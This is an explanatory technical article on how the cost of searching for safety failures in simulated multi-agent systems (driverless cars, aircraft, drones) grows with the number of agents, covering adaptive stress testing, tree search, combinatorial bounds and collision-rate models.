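# How the cost of searching for failures grows with the number of interacting agents

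## What is a failure search, and how is its cost measured?

A failure search is a computer search for circumstances in which an automated system breaks a safety requirement. Engineers run such searches before deploying a driverless car, a drone or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software. They place the system in a simulator, vary what happens around it, and look for a sequence of events that ends in a crash or another forbidden outcome. The main alternative is formal verification, which proves mathematically that no failure can occur. It often scales poorly to large systems because it must consider every possible execution, as Corso, Moss and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). Searching scales better, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

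Most of these systems share a road or an airspace with other agents, and a failure often depends on what several of them do. Testers commonly keep the search manageable by limiting the number of other agents and what they can do. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that this can remove the complexity that produces rare but important failures. How realistic a test can be therefore depends on how much more searching each added agent requires.

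### A car on a motorway

Suppose a driverless car is merging onto a motorway where four other cars are travelling. The driving software is the system under test. The simulator tracks the positions and speeds of all five cars and updates them every half second, so a ten-second run has 20 steps. The failure event is a collision involving the driverless car.

A disturbance is whatever the search controls at one step. Here it is the acceleration or braking of another driver, but Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* also lists sensor noise and weather. If the search controls all four other drivers, it picks four accelerations at every step, which together make up one joint disturbance. The driving software then reacts, the simulator advances by one step, and the search picks again.

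Testers can run the search without knowing how the driving software works or seeing its code, which they call a black-box setting. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer require only three functions from the simulator: one resets it to the starting state, one advances it by a step and returns the step's probability and whether a failure occurred, and one returns whether the run is over.

The search may vary the behaviour of only some of the agents in a simulation. These are called the perturbed agents. On the motorway, testers might perturb only the two nearest cars and leave the other two to a fixed model of an ordinary driver. Those two still take up road, react, and make each step slower to compute, but they add nothing to the choices the search has to make. In a standard benchmark called "Chasing cars", five cars drive in a line. The search controls only the first car's throttle and brake, and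 a fixed algorithm drives the other four, so results on this benchmark are for one perturbed agent even though five are present. A yearly competition between failure-search tools uses the benchmark (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

### Adaptive stress testing

Much of the research on multi-agent failure search builds on adaptive stress testing (AST), which looks for the most likely path to a failure. Its developers first applied it to aircraft collision avoidance in 2015, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same formulation to ships' control systems. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* why the search must consider likelihood. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, so a search that accepts any collision will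 find collisions that almost never happen and that no driving software could have avoided.

AST treats the search as a sequential decision problem, or Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is the state of the simulator at step $t$. The action is the disturbance $x_t$, chosen by an adversary, which is simply the algorithm that does the searching. A probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, built from data or expert judgement, gives the likelihood of each disturbance in ordinary traffic. With $E$ for the set of failure states, the aim is to

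$$\text{maximise } \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in } E.$$

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves decisions by trial and reward, needs this aim in the form of a reward. Lee and colleagues use

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

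The quantity $d$ is the miss distance, for instance the smallest gap between two cars during the run. A run that misses by one metre scores better than one that misses by thirty, so the search can improve before it has found any failure. The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, so adding up the rewards of a run gives the log-probability of its disturbances.

Some invented numbers for the motorway example show why the size of $R_E$ matters. At each step, one perturbed car drives normally with probability 0.9 and brakes hard with probability 0.01. A run of 20 steps with two hard brakes and a collision has a log-probability of about −11.1. A collision that takes five hard brakes scores about −24.6, so the reward correctly ranks it lower. But a run of entirely normal driving that misses by three metres scores −2.1 − 3 = −5.1. If $R_E$ were zero, this near miss would score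 higher than both collisions. With $R_E$ at 100, the collisions score 88.9 and 75.4, so the search first looks for a failure and then for a more probable one.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that errors in AST's probability model carry over into its results, and that AST can settle on a failure that is only locally the most likely. They also point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure path is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other single failure path. The total probability of failure can be far higher, because it is the sum over all failure paths.

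**Monte Carlo tree search** is the original way of solving the problem. The algorithm builds a tree whose branches are sequences of disturbances from the starting state. In each run it follows the tree downwards, at each point taking the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after that choice so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours disturbances it has seldom tried. When it leaves the tree it adds one new node, plays random disturbances until the run ends, and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path. Because accelerations are continuous, there is always another disturbance to try, so a further rule allows a new one only while the number already tried at a node is below $kN(s)^{\alpha}$. With the values Lee and colleagues used for aircraft ($k$ = 0.5,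 $\alpha$ = 0.85), 2,000 visits to the starting state allow about 320 different first moves. Their version picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator in place of the disturbance itself, which lets it work when the simulator's state is hidden. With several perturbed agents this has a drawback. One seed fixes everybody's behaviour at once, and the search cannot keep a good move by one agent while it changes another's.

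A **learned adversary** replaces the tree with a neural network that takes the current state and returns a probability distribution over disturbances. The algorithm runs a batch of simulations with disturbances sampled from this distribution, then adjusts the network's weights to make high-reward disturbances more probable. What the network learns in one state carries over to similar states, whereas a tree search has to explore each branch from scratch, and the network never has to represent a whole sequence of disturbances. In 2021, Corso and colleagues considered the approach well suited to long runs for this reason, but cautioned that it can need many runs and that its training can be brittle. In the 2026 competition that Khandait and colleagues report, a learned adversary named CRLFal worked within a budget of 100 runs per search, while most other tools had 1,500. Part of its advantage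 comes from a reward at every step for behaviour that contributes to the violation, so it gets feedback before a run ends.

### Three goals

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, and a cost figure means little unless we know which task it refers to. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that causes a failure, and it can stop once it finds one. Most-likely failure analysis, the task AST performs, must continue after the first failure because a more probable one may exist. It has no natural stopping point, so in practice testers end it when the budget runs out or the answer stops improving.

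Estimating the failure probability is a different task from finding a failure. It requires measuring how often the system would fail if the disturbances followed their ordinary probabilities. Failures found by an adversary are of no direct use for this, because the adversary went looking for them. If the driverless car collides in one run out of 100,000, Monte Carlo sampling needs 100,000 runs on average to produce one collision, and many more to measure the rate precisely. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. A method that finds failures quickly may still be hopeless at estimating their probability. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats finding failures (falsification) and estimating their probability as separate problems.

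### Measures of cost

The simplest measure is the number of simulator runs. It works well when the simulator takes up most of the time, and a single run can take tens of seconds, according to *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They allowed every method the same number of simulator runs and counted the new failures each one found. Their own method trains a model to predict how a test would unfold, and simulates only the tests that look promising. Its best versions found 29% more new failures than the strongest competitor in parking, 22% more in humanoid balance and 79% more in driving. The predicted runs also take computing time, but this measure doesn't count them.

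Simulator steps are a finer measure than the number of runs, useful when runs differ in length. Wall-clock time is how long a tester waits, but it depends on the hardware and on how many runs can go on at once, so it can rank two methods differently from the number of runs. Suppose a tree search finds a collision on the motorway after 300 runs of 30 seconds each. Each run depends on the results of earlier ones, so they have to be done in order, which takes two and a half hours. Random sampling needs 2,000 runs, almost seven times as many, but they are independent and take only 20 minutes on 50 machines.

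Time to first failure can be measured in runs, simulated hours or computing time. The find rate is also ambiguous, because it can be the share of searches that find a failure or the share of runs that fail. Lee and colleagues report a find rate of 18%, meaning that 18 of 100 searches ended in a near mid-air collision. Each search consisted of 2,000 runs, so 18% is not the share of runs that failed.

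The two measures can also conflict, as they do on the Chasing cars benchmark. Each tool in the 2026 competition had ten attempts at making neighbouring cars come too close together, and Khandait and colleagues average the number of runs over successful attempts only. ARIsTEO, which first tries tests on a faster approximate model, succeeded in eight attempts and needed 231.4 runs on average. ATheNA, which uses hints written by an engineer, succeeded in three and needed 46.7. ATheNA's average is about a fifth of ARIsTEO's only because it leaves out seven unsuccessful attempts. If every unsuccessful attempt counts as the full 1,500 runs, ARIsTEO needed about 610 runs per failure found and ATheNA about 3,550. CRLFal did better than both on this requirement, with ten successes and an average of 39.8 runs, though no tool was best across the whole set of benchmarks.

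In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) compared tree search with a learned adversary on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They had written the two programs separately, so running times were not comparable and they counted simulator steps instead. With one pedestrian, tree search took 491 million steps and the learned adversary 800,000. The tree-search figure is the average of 100 searches multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result, so a single search took about 4.9 million steps. When the pedestrian started two metres further back, the published tree-search figure fell to 1.85 million, or 18,500 steps for a single search, which was fewer than the learned adversary took. The counts also end at different points, since tree search ran to the first collision and the learned adversary ran until its network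 had settled on a likely one.

In the same experiment, adding a second pedestrian raised the tree-search figure by a factor of 3.3, but moving the single pedestrian's starting point had changed it by a factor of 265. Comparisons between agent counts can therefore be misleading if the starting positions also differ.

### Exponential and polynomial growth

Cost grows exponentially if each added perturbed agent multiplies it by a constant factor. It grows polynomially if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of perturbed agents, such as the square or cube. The table compares two invented methods that both need 1,000 runs for one perturbed agent. The number of runs triples with each added agent for the first method and grows in proportion to the cube of the number of agents for the second.

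| Perturbed agents | Runs, tripling with each agent | Runs, growing with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 81,000 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 243,000 | 216,000 |
| 10 | 19.7 million | 1 million |
| 20 | 1.16 trillion | 8 million |

At 30 seconds per run on one machine, the cubic method needs between seven and eight years for 20 agents, which a few hundred machines would reduce to days. The exponential method needs about 1.1 million years. The number of possible joint disturbances grows exponentially, but the search time may not, because a guided search visits only a small part of the space. Small experiments may not show how a search scales either. With up to five agents, the exponential method in the table takes less time than the cubic one, so a tester who stopped there would pick the wrong method for a busy motorway.

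## How fast does the joint search space grow with each added agent?

### Counting joint disturbances

Suppose each of the other drivers on the motorway can do one of seven things at a step: keep a steady speed, brake at one of three strengths, or accelerate at one of three strengths. A search that perturbs one driver has seven disturbances to choose from. With two perturbed drivers, any of the first driver's seven options can occur together with any of the second's, which makes 49 joint disturbances. In general, $k$ disturbances per agent and $N$ perturbed agents give $k^N$ joint disturbances at each step. A run of $T$ steps contains $T$ of these choices, so the number of different sequences is

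$$(k^N)^T = k^{NT}.$$

For seven disturbances per driver and the ten-second run of 20 steps, the counts are:

| Perturbed agents | Joint disturbances at one step | Sequences over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 49 | 6.4 × 10³³ |
| 4 | 2,401 | 4.1 × 10⁶⁷ |
| 20 | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10³³⁸ |

Even the combinations in the middle column, where each driver does one thing for the whole run, soon become too many to test. At 30 seconds per run on one machine, testers could try all 49 combinations for two drivers in 25 minutes and all 2,401 for four drivers in 20 hours. Trying every combination for twenty drivers would take about 76 billion years.

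These counts include only perturbed agents. If two of five cars are perturbed, there are 49 joint disturbances per step. The formula also treats every driver as distinct, so it overcounts when some are interchangeable.

Agents and steps have the same effect on the exponent. Four drivers who each choose a new acceleration every two seconds make 4 × 5 = 20 choices in ten seconds. One driver who chooses every half second also makes 20, so both cases have 8.0 × 10¹⁶ sequences. Testers can therefore offset some added agents by letting each one change its behaviour less often, though they then miss failures that depend on finer timing.

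Failures can be easy to find even among a large number of sequences, because many sequences can contain the same failure. If four perturbed drivers cause a collision at step 8, the run ends there, and all 7⁴⁸ (about 3.7 × 10⁴⁰) sequences that start with those eight joint disturbances describe the same collision.

Real accelerations are continuous, so there are infinitely many joint disturbances even for one driver. Adding drivers increases the dimension of the search space. With one acceleration per driver per step, $N$ drivers over $T$ steps give $N \times T$ dimensions, or 80 for four drivers and 20 steps. Including steering doubles that to 160. Each added driver makes a run only slightly longer to write down, but makes the space much harder to cover. Suppose a failure occurs only when every driver's acceleration at one particular step falls within a band spanning a seventh of its range.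 The share of the space that produces the failure is then $(1/7)^N$, which shrinks as fast as the number of discrete combinations grows.

### A single failing combination

If exactly one joint disturbance causes a failure and the simulator returns only "pass" or "fail", exponential growth in the space makes the number of runs needed to find the failure grow exponentially too. Let $M = k^N$ be the number of joint disturbances, and suppose each run tests one of them. If the failing one is equally likely to be any of the $M$, any method needs at least $(M+1)/2$ runs on average.

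The proof is short. Take a method that makes no random choices. Until it finds the failure, every run returns "pass", so no result can change what it tries next, and its order of trials is fixed before the first run. If the order contains no repeats, the failing joint disturbance is equally likely to be in any position from first to last, and its average position is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + M}{M} = \frac{M+1}{2}.$$

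Repeats can only delay finding the failure. A method that makes random choices amounts to picking one of these fixed orders at random, so its average number of runs cannot be lower either. Therefore, every method needs at least this many runs for at least one placement of the failure. Trying the joint disturbances in random order without repeats achieves exactly this average, so the bound is tight.

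Doerr (2018) surveys results of this kind in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* and calls the problem "Needle". With seven disturbances per agent, the average is 4 runs for one perturbed agent, 25 for two, 1,201 for four and 4.0 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) applies the bound to hill climbers, evolutionary algorithms and ant-colony methods, all of which need at least exponential time on average to solve the problem. The bound also applies to tree search and learned adversaries, since they too get information about the system only by running the simulator.

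A yes-or-no answer gives the tester little information here, because a "pass" eliminates only the joint disturbance just tried. If each answer instead halved the remaining possibilities, 57 runs would be enough to single out one of the 8.0 × 10¹⁶ joint disturbances for twenty agents.

Prior knowledge lowers the bound because $M$ can then count only the remaining candidates. If engineers are sure that the failure involves the nearest of four drivers braking at full strength, 343 candidates remain and the average falls from 1,201 runs to 172. More failures also lower the bound. With $F$ failing joint disturbances, a random order reaches the first one after $(M+1)/(F+1)$ runs on average, so with 49 failures among the 2,401 candidates, the average is 48 runs. A failure that needs only one or two agents to act in particular ways occurs in many joint disturbances, since the other agents can do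 anything.

AST can face this worst case when testers have no suitable measure of miss distance. Lee and colleagues let them use a large constant penalty instead. The scores of two passing runs can then differ only because of how likely their disturbances were, which doesn't indicate where a failure might be.

### When closeness to failure adds up across agents

With a suitable measure of closeness, the same enormous space can be easy to search. Suppose a drone loses its control link when the total radio interference from its neighbours exceeds a limit $L$. Each of $N$ neighbours transmits at one of $k$ power settings, and the powers that reach the drone add up. The margin before failure is

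$$d(x_1, \dots, x_N) = L - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(x_i),$$

where $p_i(x_i)$ is the power arriving from neighbour $i$ at setting $x_i$. Mathematicians call such a function separable, because each term depends on one agent only.

Testers can then tune the neighbours one at a time. They try all $k$ settings of the first neighbour while the others stay fixed, keep the one that leaves the smallest margin, and move on to the second. The setting they keep for one neighbour does not depend on what the others are doing, so they never need to revisit an earlier choice. After $N \times k$ runs the interference is as high as it can be, and if any joint disturbance breaks the link, this one does. With seven settings each, twenty neighbours have 8.0 × 10¹⁶ joint disturbances but need only 140 runs, or 121 if the testers don't repeat the run they already have at the start of each round.

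Doerr gives the same limit of $N+1$ runs for agents with two options each. The limit also holds for functions that are not sums, as long as changing an agent to its better option always helps, whatever the others do. If the simulator's score is the number of agents on their better option, the testers need even fewer runs, because a number of random joint disturbances proportional to $N/\log N$ is very likely to reveal every agent's better option. The testers can choose all of these disturbances in advance and run them at the same time.

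Finding the most likely failure takes more work. If the simulator reports the margin exactly, the 121 runs are enough to calculate how much each setting of each neighbour adds. A computer must then find, without further runs, the most probable combination that exceeds the limit. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. Counting only simulator runs leaves out this computing time. Doerr gives an example from graph theory, in which an algorithm must find the largest group of points that are all connected to each other. The algorithm can learn the whole graph with about $n^2/2$ queries for $n$ points, but may then need exponential time to work out the answer.

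Traffic is seldom separable, because the effect of one driver's action usually depends on what the others do. For example, suppose a driverless car merging into a gap between two others normally comes no closer than 8 metres to either. If only the car in front brakes, the driverless car drops back early and the smallest distance is 10 metres. If only the car behind accelerates, the driverless car pulls ahead and the smallest distance is 9 metres. If both happen at once, the driverless car has no room and crashes. A search that tunes one driver at a time never finds this collision, because each change on its own makes a collision look less likely.

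Doerr's survey also covers "Jump" functions, which fall between the two extremes. The score counts how many agents are on the right option, but it drops to zero when only a few are still wrong, so the last few must all change at once. Suppose there are twenty agents with two options each, and the score gives no guidance once fewer than three are wrong. A simple evolutionary method keeps one joint disturbance, switches each agent with probability 1/20, and accepts the result if the score is no lower. Once only three agents are wrong, the chance of switching exactly those three is about 1 in 19,000, so the method needs about 19,000 more runs on average. With a separable score, the search would take at most 21 runs in total, and with pass-or-fail answers it would take about 524,000. For $N$ agents, the evolutionary method's expected number of runs grows as $N^{g}$, where $g$ is the number of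 agents that must change together. This is polynomial when $g$ is fixed, but impractical when $g$ is high.

### How tree search copes with many possible moves

Basic Monte Carlo tree search tries every available move from a state before repeating any, because the rule described earlier adds a bonus that grows without limit as the number of visits to a move approaches zero. With four perturbed drivers and seven options each, a search would spend its first 2,401 runs on different opening moves, so Lee and colleagues' budget of 2,000 runs would run out before the search repeated one. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) notes that with continuous moves the search never tries the same one twice, which leaves a very shallow tree.

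The standard remedy is **progressive widening**, the limit on new moves that Lee and colleagues applied in the aircraft tests. The limit on how many different moves the search can try from a state depends on how often it has visited that state. Once it reaches the limit, the search must repeat a move, which improves its estimate of that move's value. According to *A0C* (2018), Coulom introduced the idea in 2007 for problems with a finite list of moves, and it later proved effective for continuous problems too. *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs* (2025) still gives the limit in the same form.

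This limit does not depend on the number of agents, so the tree stays a manageable size but covers a shrinking part of the space as agents are added. With the aircraft settings, 2,000 visits allow about 320 first moves. That is more than enough for all 49 joint disturbances of two drivers, but it is 13% of the 2,401 for four drivers and about four in every 10¹⁵ for twenty. The limit admits all 49 after roughly 220 visits and all 2,401 after about 21,000. Each added driver multiplies the number of joint disturbances by 7 but the visits needed to admit them all by about 9.9, because widening uses some visits to repeat moves already tried.

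The search tries even fewer options at later steps. If 2,000 visits are spread evenly over 320 first moves, each move gets about six, and the same limit allows two or three second moves after each. Random disturbances fill most of the remaining steps. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that tree search with progressive widening approaches the best solution as the number of runs increases. The guarantee does not depend on the number of agents, but it sets no upper limit on how many runs a tester will need.

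Some planners keep a separate list of moves for each agent. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) applies progressive widening to each vehicle's list. *Marginal Utility for Planning in Continuous or Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2020) describes NaïveMCTS, which builds a joint move by sampling each component's action independently. With ten options per agent, twenty agents need only 200 list entries, though these still combine in 10²⁰ ways. Separate lists should help most when the problem is close to separable, meaning an option that works well for one agent still works well when the others change theirs.

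**Seed actions** are another way to avoid long lists. In the seed-based version of AST, one seed sets the disturbances of all perturbed agents, so a move is a single seed whether there are two agents or twenty, and the algorithm needs no changes when testers add an agent. There are too many seeds to try them all, so the search still needs progressive widening. Some versions of widening also limit the number of states that can follow a move, but this is unnecessary here because each seed leads to exactly one next state (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*).

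Lee and colleagues choose new seeds uniformly, and the simulator turns them into disturbances with their ordinary probabilities. A new seed is therefore no more likely to produce a particular joint disturbance than Monte Carlo sampling is. If four drivers each brake hard independently with probability 0.01, a new seed makes all four do so at a given step once in 100 million tries on average. An explicit list would include this joint disturbance among its 2,401 entries, so searching by seed can be much slower for rare combinations. Neighbouring seeds also produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot improve a promising seed by adjusting it slightly.

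The tree search can keep a useful seed and build on it at later steps. Suppose a collision requires two drivers to brake hard together at step 5 and again at step 12. Ordinary sampling produces both events in one run out of 100 million. If the miss distance shrinks after the first event, the tree search can replay the seeds up to that point and look only for the second. In the ideal case, finding both events would take about 20,000 tries in total, or 2 million if three drivers must brake together. The work then no longer grows exponentially with the number of rare steps, but each added driver still multiplies it by 100.

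### State explosion in formal verification

Formal verification also gets harder as agents are added, although it works from a full description of the system and can avoid the bound for a single failing combination. If a line of the program triggers the failure when four drivers do four particular things, a verifier can find that combination in the code without running the program. The difficulty is the number of states the whole system can be in, because $N$ components with $m$ possible states each can have up to $m^N$ states between them. *Reachability in Cooperating Systems with Architectural Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (Majster-Cederbaum and Semmelrock, 2013) describes this growth, which researchers call the state explosion problem.

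The joint state space includes every agent in the simulation, whether or not it is perturbed. If a coarse model gives each car 200 positions and 10 speeds, one car has 2,000 states and five cars have 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joint states. The cars may reach only a fraction of these. For example, if two perturbed drivers have 49 possible joint actions per step and the other three drivers follow fixed rules, the system can be in at most 49³ = 117,649 different states three steps after a fixed start.

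A verifier can also save work by recording the states it has reached. When two sequences of disturbances lead to the same state, it needs to continue from that state only once. Two perturbed drivers can produce 6.4 × 10³³ sequences over 20 steps, but the five cars can reach at most 3.2 × 10¹⁶ states. Lengthening the run therefore does not multiply the work the way adding a car can.

The central question in this field is reachability, or whether the system can get from its starting state to a given state, such as a collision. If the number of states is finite, a computer can in principle always answer it by building the whole graph of states and searching it. *Reachability problems for communicating finite state machines* starts from this fact and concentrates on systems that may have infinitely many states, where an exhaustive search may never end.

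For finite systems, reachability is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The obstacle is time rather than memory, because every known general method can take exponentially long, while writing down one state of the whole system takes little space.

Limiting who interacts with whom does not remove the difficulty. Majster-Cederbaum and Semmelrock prove that reachability, the question of whether a system can reach a given state, remains PSPACE-complete when the components form a line and each interacts only with its neighbours, or when they form a star around one central component. In their proof for the line, each component acts as one cell of a computer's memory, and neighbours pass control back and forth. A line of simple components can then carry out any computation that fits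 in that memory, so deciding whether the line reaches a certain state means determining how the computation ends. A queue of cars is also a line, but ordinary drivers don't behave like memory cells, so a particular traffic model may be far easier to check than this worst case.

PSPACE-completeness does not prove that exponential time is necessary. Wehar (2025), in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, studies the closely related problem of deciding whether some sequence of symbols, read by several finite-state machines, brings all of them to an accepting state. Searching the combined machine takes $m^{O(N)}$ time for $N$ machines and an input of size $m$, but Wehar's lower bound, proved without any assumptions, is only about $m^2$. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time method, but that conjecture was still open in late November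 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a "warmup" for the main problem.

Stronger lower bounds rest on unproved assumptions, and one of them recently failed. *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (2024) cites a result that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can solve the problem for $N$ machines with $m$ states each in time $m^{N-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. That hypothesis implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof in October 2026 that the ordinary hypothesis is false. The strong one is therefore false too, and the 2024 argument no longer supports the bound. Wehar derives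 a similar bound from the Binary Space Conjecture, which is about how much time is needed to replace a small amount of memory combined with lucky guesses.

This has not made verification tools faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The $(M+1)/2$ bound for black-box testing is unaffected, because it counts simulator runs and does not depend on any hypothesis about computing time.

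## Does adding agents bring the first failure sooner or later?

Adding agents can bring the first failure sooner, even though it enlarges the search space, because each added agent can also add ways to fail. With more cars on a motorway, more pairs can collide, so the first collision between any two cars tends to come sooner. But a failure that requires every driver to make a mistake at once becomes rarer with each added driver. Monte Carlo sampling shows these effects most clearly because it runs the simulator with its ordinary probabilities, so no search method influences the result.

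### If any two agents can collide

A group of $N$ agents contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose each pair collides at a small constant rate $h$, independently of the others. The chance that one pair has not collided by time $t$ is $e^{-ht}$, and the chance that no pair has is the product over all pairs:

$$e^{-h\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,t}.$$

The total rate is therefore $hN(N-1)/2$, and the expected time to the first collision is its inverse. If each pair collides once per 1,000 simulated hours, two agents take 1,000 hours on average to produce a collision. Ten agents form 45 pairs and take 22 hours. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and take 12 minutes. $N$ includes agents that aren't perturbed, because other cars can still hit a car that follows a fixed driver model.

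Air traffic researchers call this the gas model, because molecules in an ideal gas meet in the same way. They usually count conflicts, which are predicted losses of the required separation, rather than collisions. In *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (2018), Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues simulated almost three million flights at ten traffic levels, with 58 to 1,117 aircraft in a fixed region. The number of conflicts at any moment rose with the square of the number of aircraft. This supports the counting argument, but the simulated aircraft moved independently by design, flying in random directions and never manoeuvring to avoid each other. Real aircraft do manoeuvre to avoid each other, so real traffic may behave differently.

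### Other definitions of failure

Testers of a driverless car usually want to know about collisions that involve that car. One agent belongs to $N-1$ pairs, so its failure rate is $h(N-1)$, which grows in proportion to the number of other agents. In *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (2025), the collision frequency of one robot in a sparse crowd is likewise proportional to the density of the others. *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (2026) defines separate measures for the chance that one aircraft meets a conflict while crossing a region and for the number of conflicts per hour in the whole region. Under the pairwise model, the rate for the whole group is $N/2$ times the rate for one agent, so with 100 aircraft, confusing the two rates would cause a 50-fold error.

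Other failures need $m$ agents to misbehave together, such as three drones that must all transmit at full power to jam a receiver. If any $m$ agents will do, and each group of $m$ causes a failure at rate $h_m$, the total rate is

$$h_m \binom{N}{m},$$

which grows roughly as $N^m$ when $N$ is much larger than $m$. Failures that need more agents therefore start out rarer but catch up as the group grows. Suppose each agent misbehaves in one minute out of 100. With ten agents, there are on average 37 times as many misbehaving pairs as misbehaving trios. With 100 agents, there are only three times as many. If the failure needs $m$ particular agents, such as the four cars around the driverless car, adding agents elsewhere leaves the rate unchanged.

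A failure that needs all $N$ agents becomes exponentially rarer as $N$ grows. For example, suppose a group of drones loses contact with its base only when every drone's radio is out. If each radio is out one hour in ten, independently of the others, all of them are out in a fraction $0.1^N$ of hours. Two drones lose contact after 100 hours on average, but ten drones take 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. The added agents make the system safer here because they act as backups.

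The table gives the expected simulated time to the first failure. It uses the rates above and assumes that each group of three fails once per 100,000 hours.

| What counts as a failure | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair collides | 1,000 hours | 22 hours | 12 minutes |
| One chosen agent collides | 1,000 hours | 111 hours | 10 hours |
| Any three agents misbehave together | Impossible | 833 hours | 37 minutes |
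| All agents misbehave together | 100 hours | 10¹⁰ hours | 10¹⁰⁰ hours |

### Computing time per failure found

A simulated hour takes more computing time when more agents are present. The computing time per failure is that time divided by the number of failures per simulated hour.

A simulator has to update every agent, so the cost of a step normally grows at least linearly with the number of agents. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) reports roughly linear growth in running time and memory for the driving simulator openPASS when each car runs its own copy of a driver model. *Nocturne* (2022), which describes an earlier driving simulator, also reports seemingly linear growth with the number of controlled agents. The cost grows quadratically if the simulator computes an interaction for every pair of agents, as in the crowd simulations of *Universal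 scaling in bidirectional flows of self-avoiding agents* (2019).

Simulators can avoid much of this work by ignoring distant pairs. A common method divides the space into cells at least as wide as the distance over which agents interact, then compares each agent only with those in its own and neighbouring cells. If the space grows in proportion to the number of agents, each cell holds about the same number and the work grows linearly. In a fixed space the cells fill up, so the number of comparisons still grows quadratically, but it is much smaller than if every pair were compared. *High-Performance and Scalable Agent-Based Simulation with BioDynaMo* (2023) reports that simulations ran up to 191 times faster with a grid of cells than with a tree-based method for finding neighbours.

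Another way to keep growth linear is to let each agent react to a fixed number of neighbours. In *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots*, Shrestha, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) did this in simulations of robots 6 centimetres long. Computing one step took at least 37 milliseconds for 10 robots, 93 for 25, 184 for 50 and 374 for 100.

In openPASS, a 60-second scenario with one car took about two seconds to run, or two minutes of computing per simulated hour. If each additional agent adds another two minutes, two agents need four minutes per simulated hour. At 1,000 simulated hours per collision, that is about 67 hours of computing for each collision. The next table repeats the calculation for larger groups and for a simulator whose computing time grows quadratically from the same starting point.

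| Failure and cost per step | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, linear cost | 67 hours | 7.4 hours | 40 minutes |
| Any pair, quadratic cost | 67 hours | 37 hours | 34 hours |
| One chosen agent, linear cost | 67 hours | 37 hours | 34 hours |
| One chosen agent, quadratic cost | 67 hours | 185 hours | 1,684 hours |

When the computing needed for each step grows with the square of the number of agents, it almost cancels the benefit of having more pairs. If the tester is looking for failures that involve one chosen agent, the extra computing outweighs the benefit, so the tester waits longer for each failure even though failures are more frequent in simulated time. When a failure needs all agents, adding agents makes the failure rate fall exponentially and also increases the computing needed for each step.

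### When agents affect one another

The pairwise model treats $h$ as a constant, but $h$ depends on how much space the agents share. In Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, the probability that two aircraft are in conflict at a given moment, when both can fly in any direction, is

$$p_2 = \frac{2DVt}{A},$$

where $D$ is the required separation, $V$ the speed, $t$ how far ahead the aircraft look for conflicts and $A$ the area. If the area doubles whenever the number of aircraft doubles, $p_2$ halves and the total number of conflicts grows linearly instead of quadratically. Adding ten cars to the same kilometre of motorway is therefore a different test from adding ten cars and lengthening the road to match.

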